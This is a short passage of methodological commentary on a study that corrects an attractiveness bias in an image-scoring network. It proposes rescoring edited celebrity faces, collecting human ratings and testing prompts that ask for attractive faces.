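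Mannering and colleagues could tell these cases apart by rescoring their 16,000 edited celebrity faces with the correction. The score change from the "attractive" edit should fall to about zero, while the change from better lighting on the same face should stay the same. People, or a second network, should rate how much each edit changed the face's attractiveness, because the correction depends on the first network and would share its mistakes.

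The test should also include prompts that ask for an attractive or an unattractive face. The researchers want attractiveness to count when the prompt requests it, but their formula doesn't use the prompt, so it would lower the score of a picture that correctly shows "a photo of an attractive face". If a developer uses ReNO to optimise the corrected score, it could also produce faces that people find attractive but the network underrates. Human ratings of those faces would show whether this happens.
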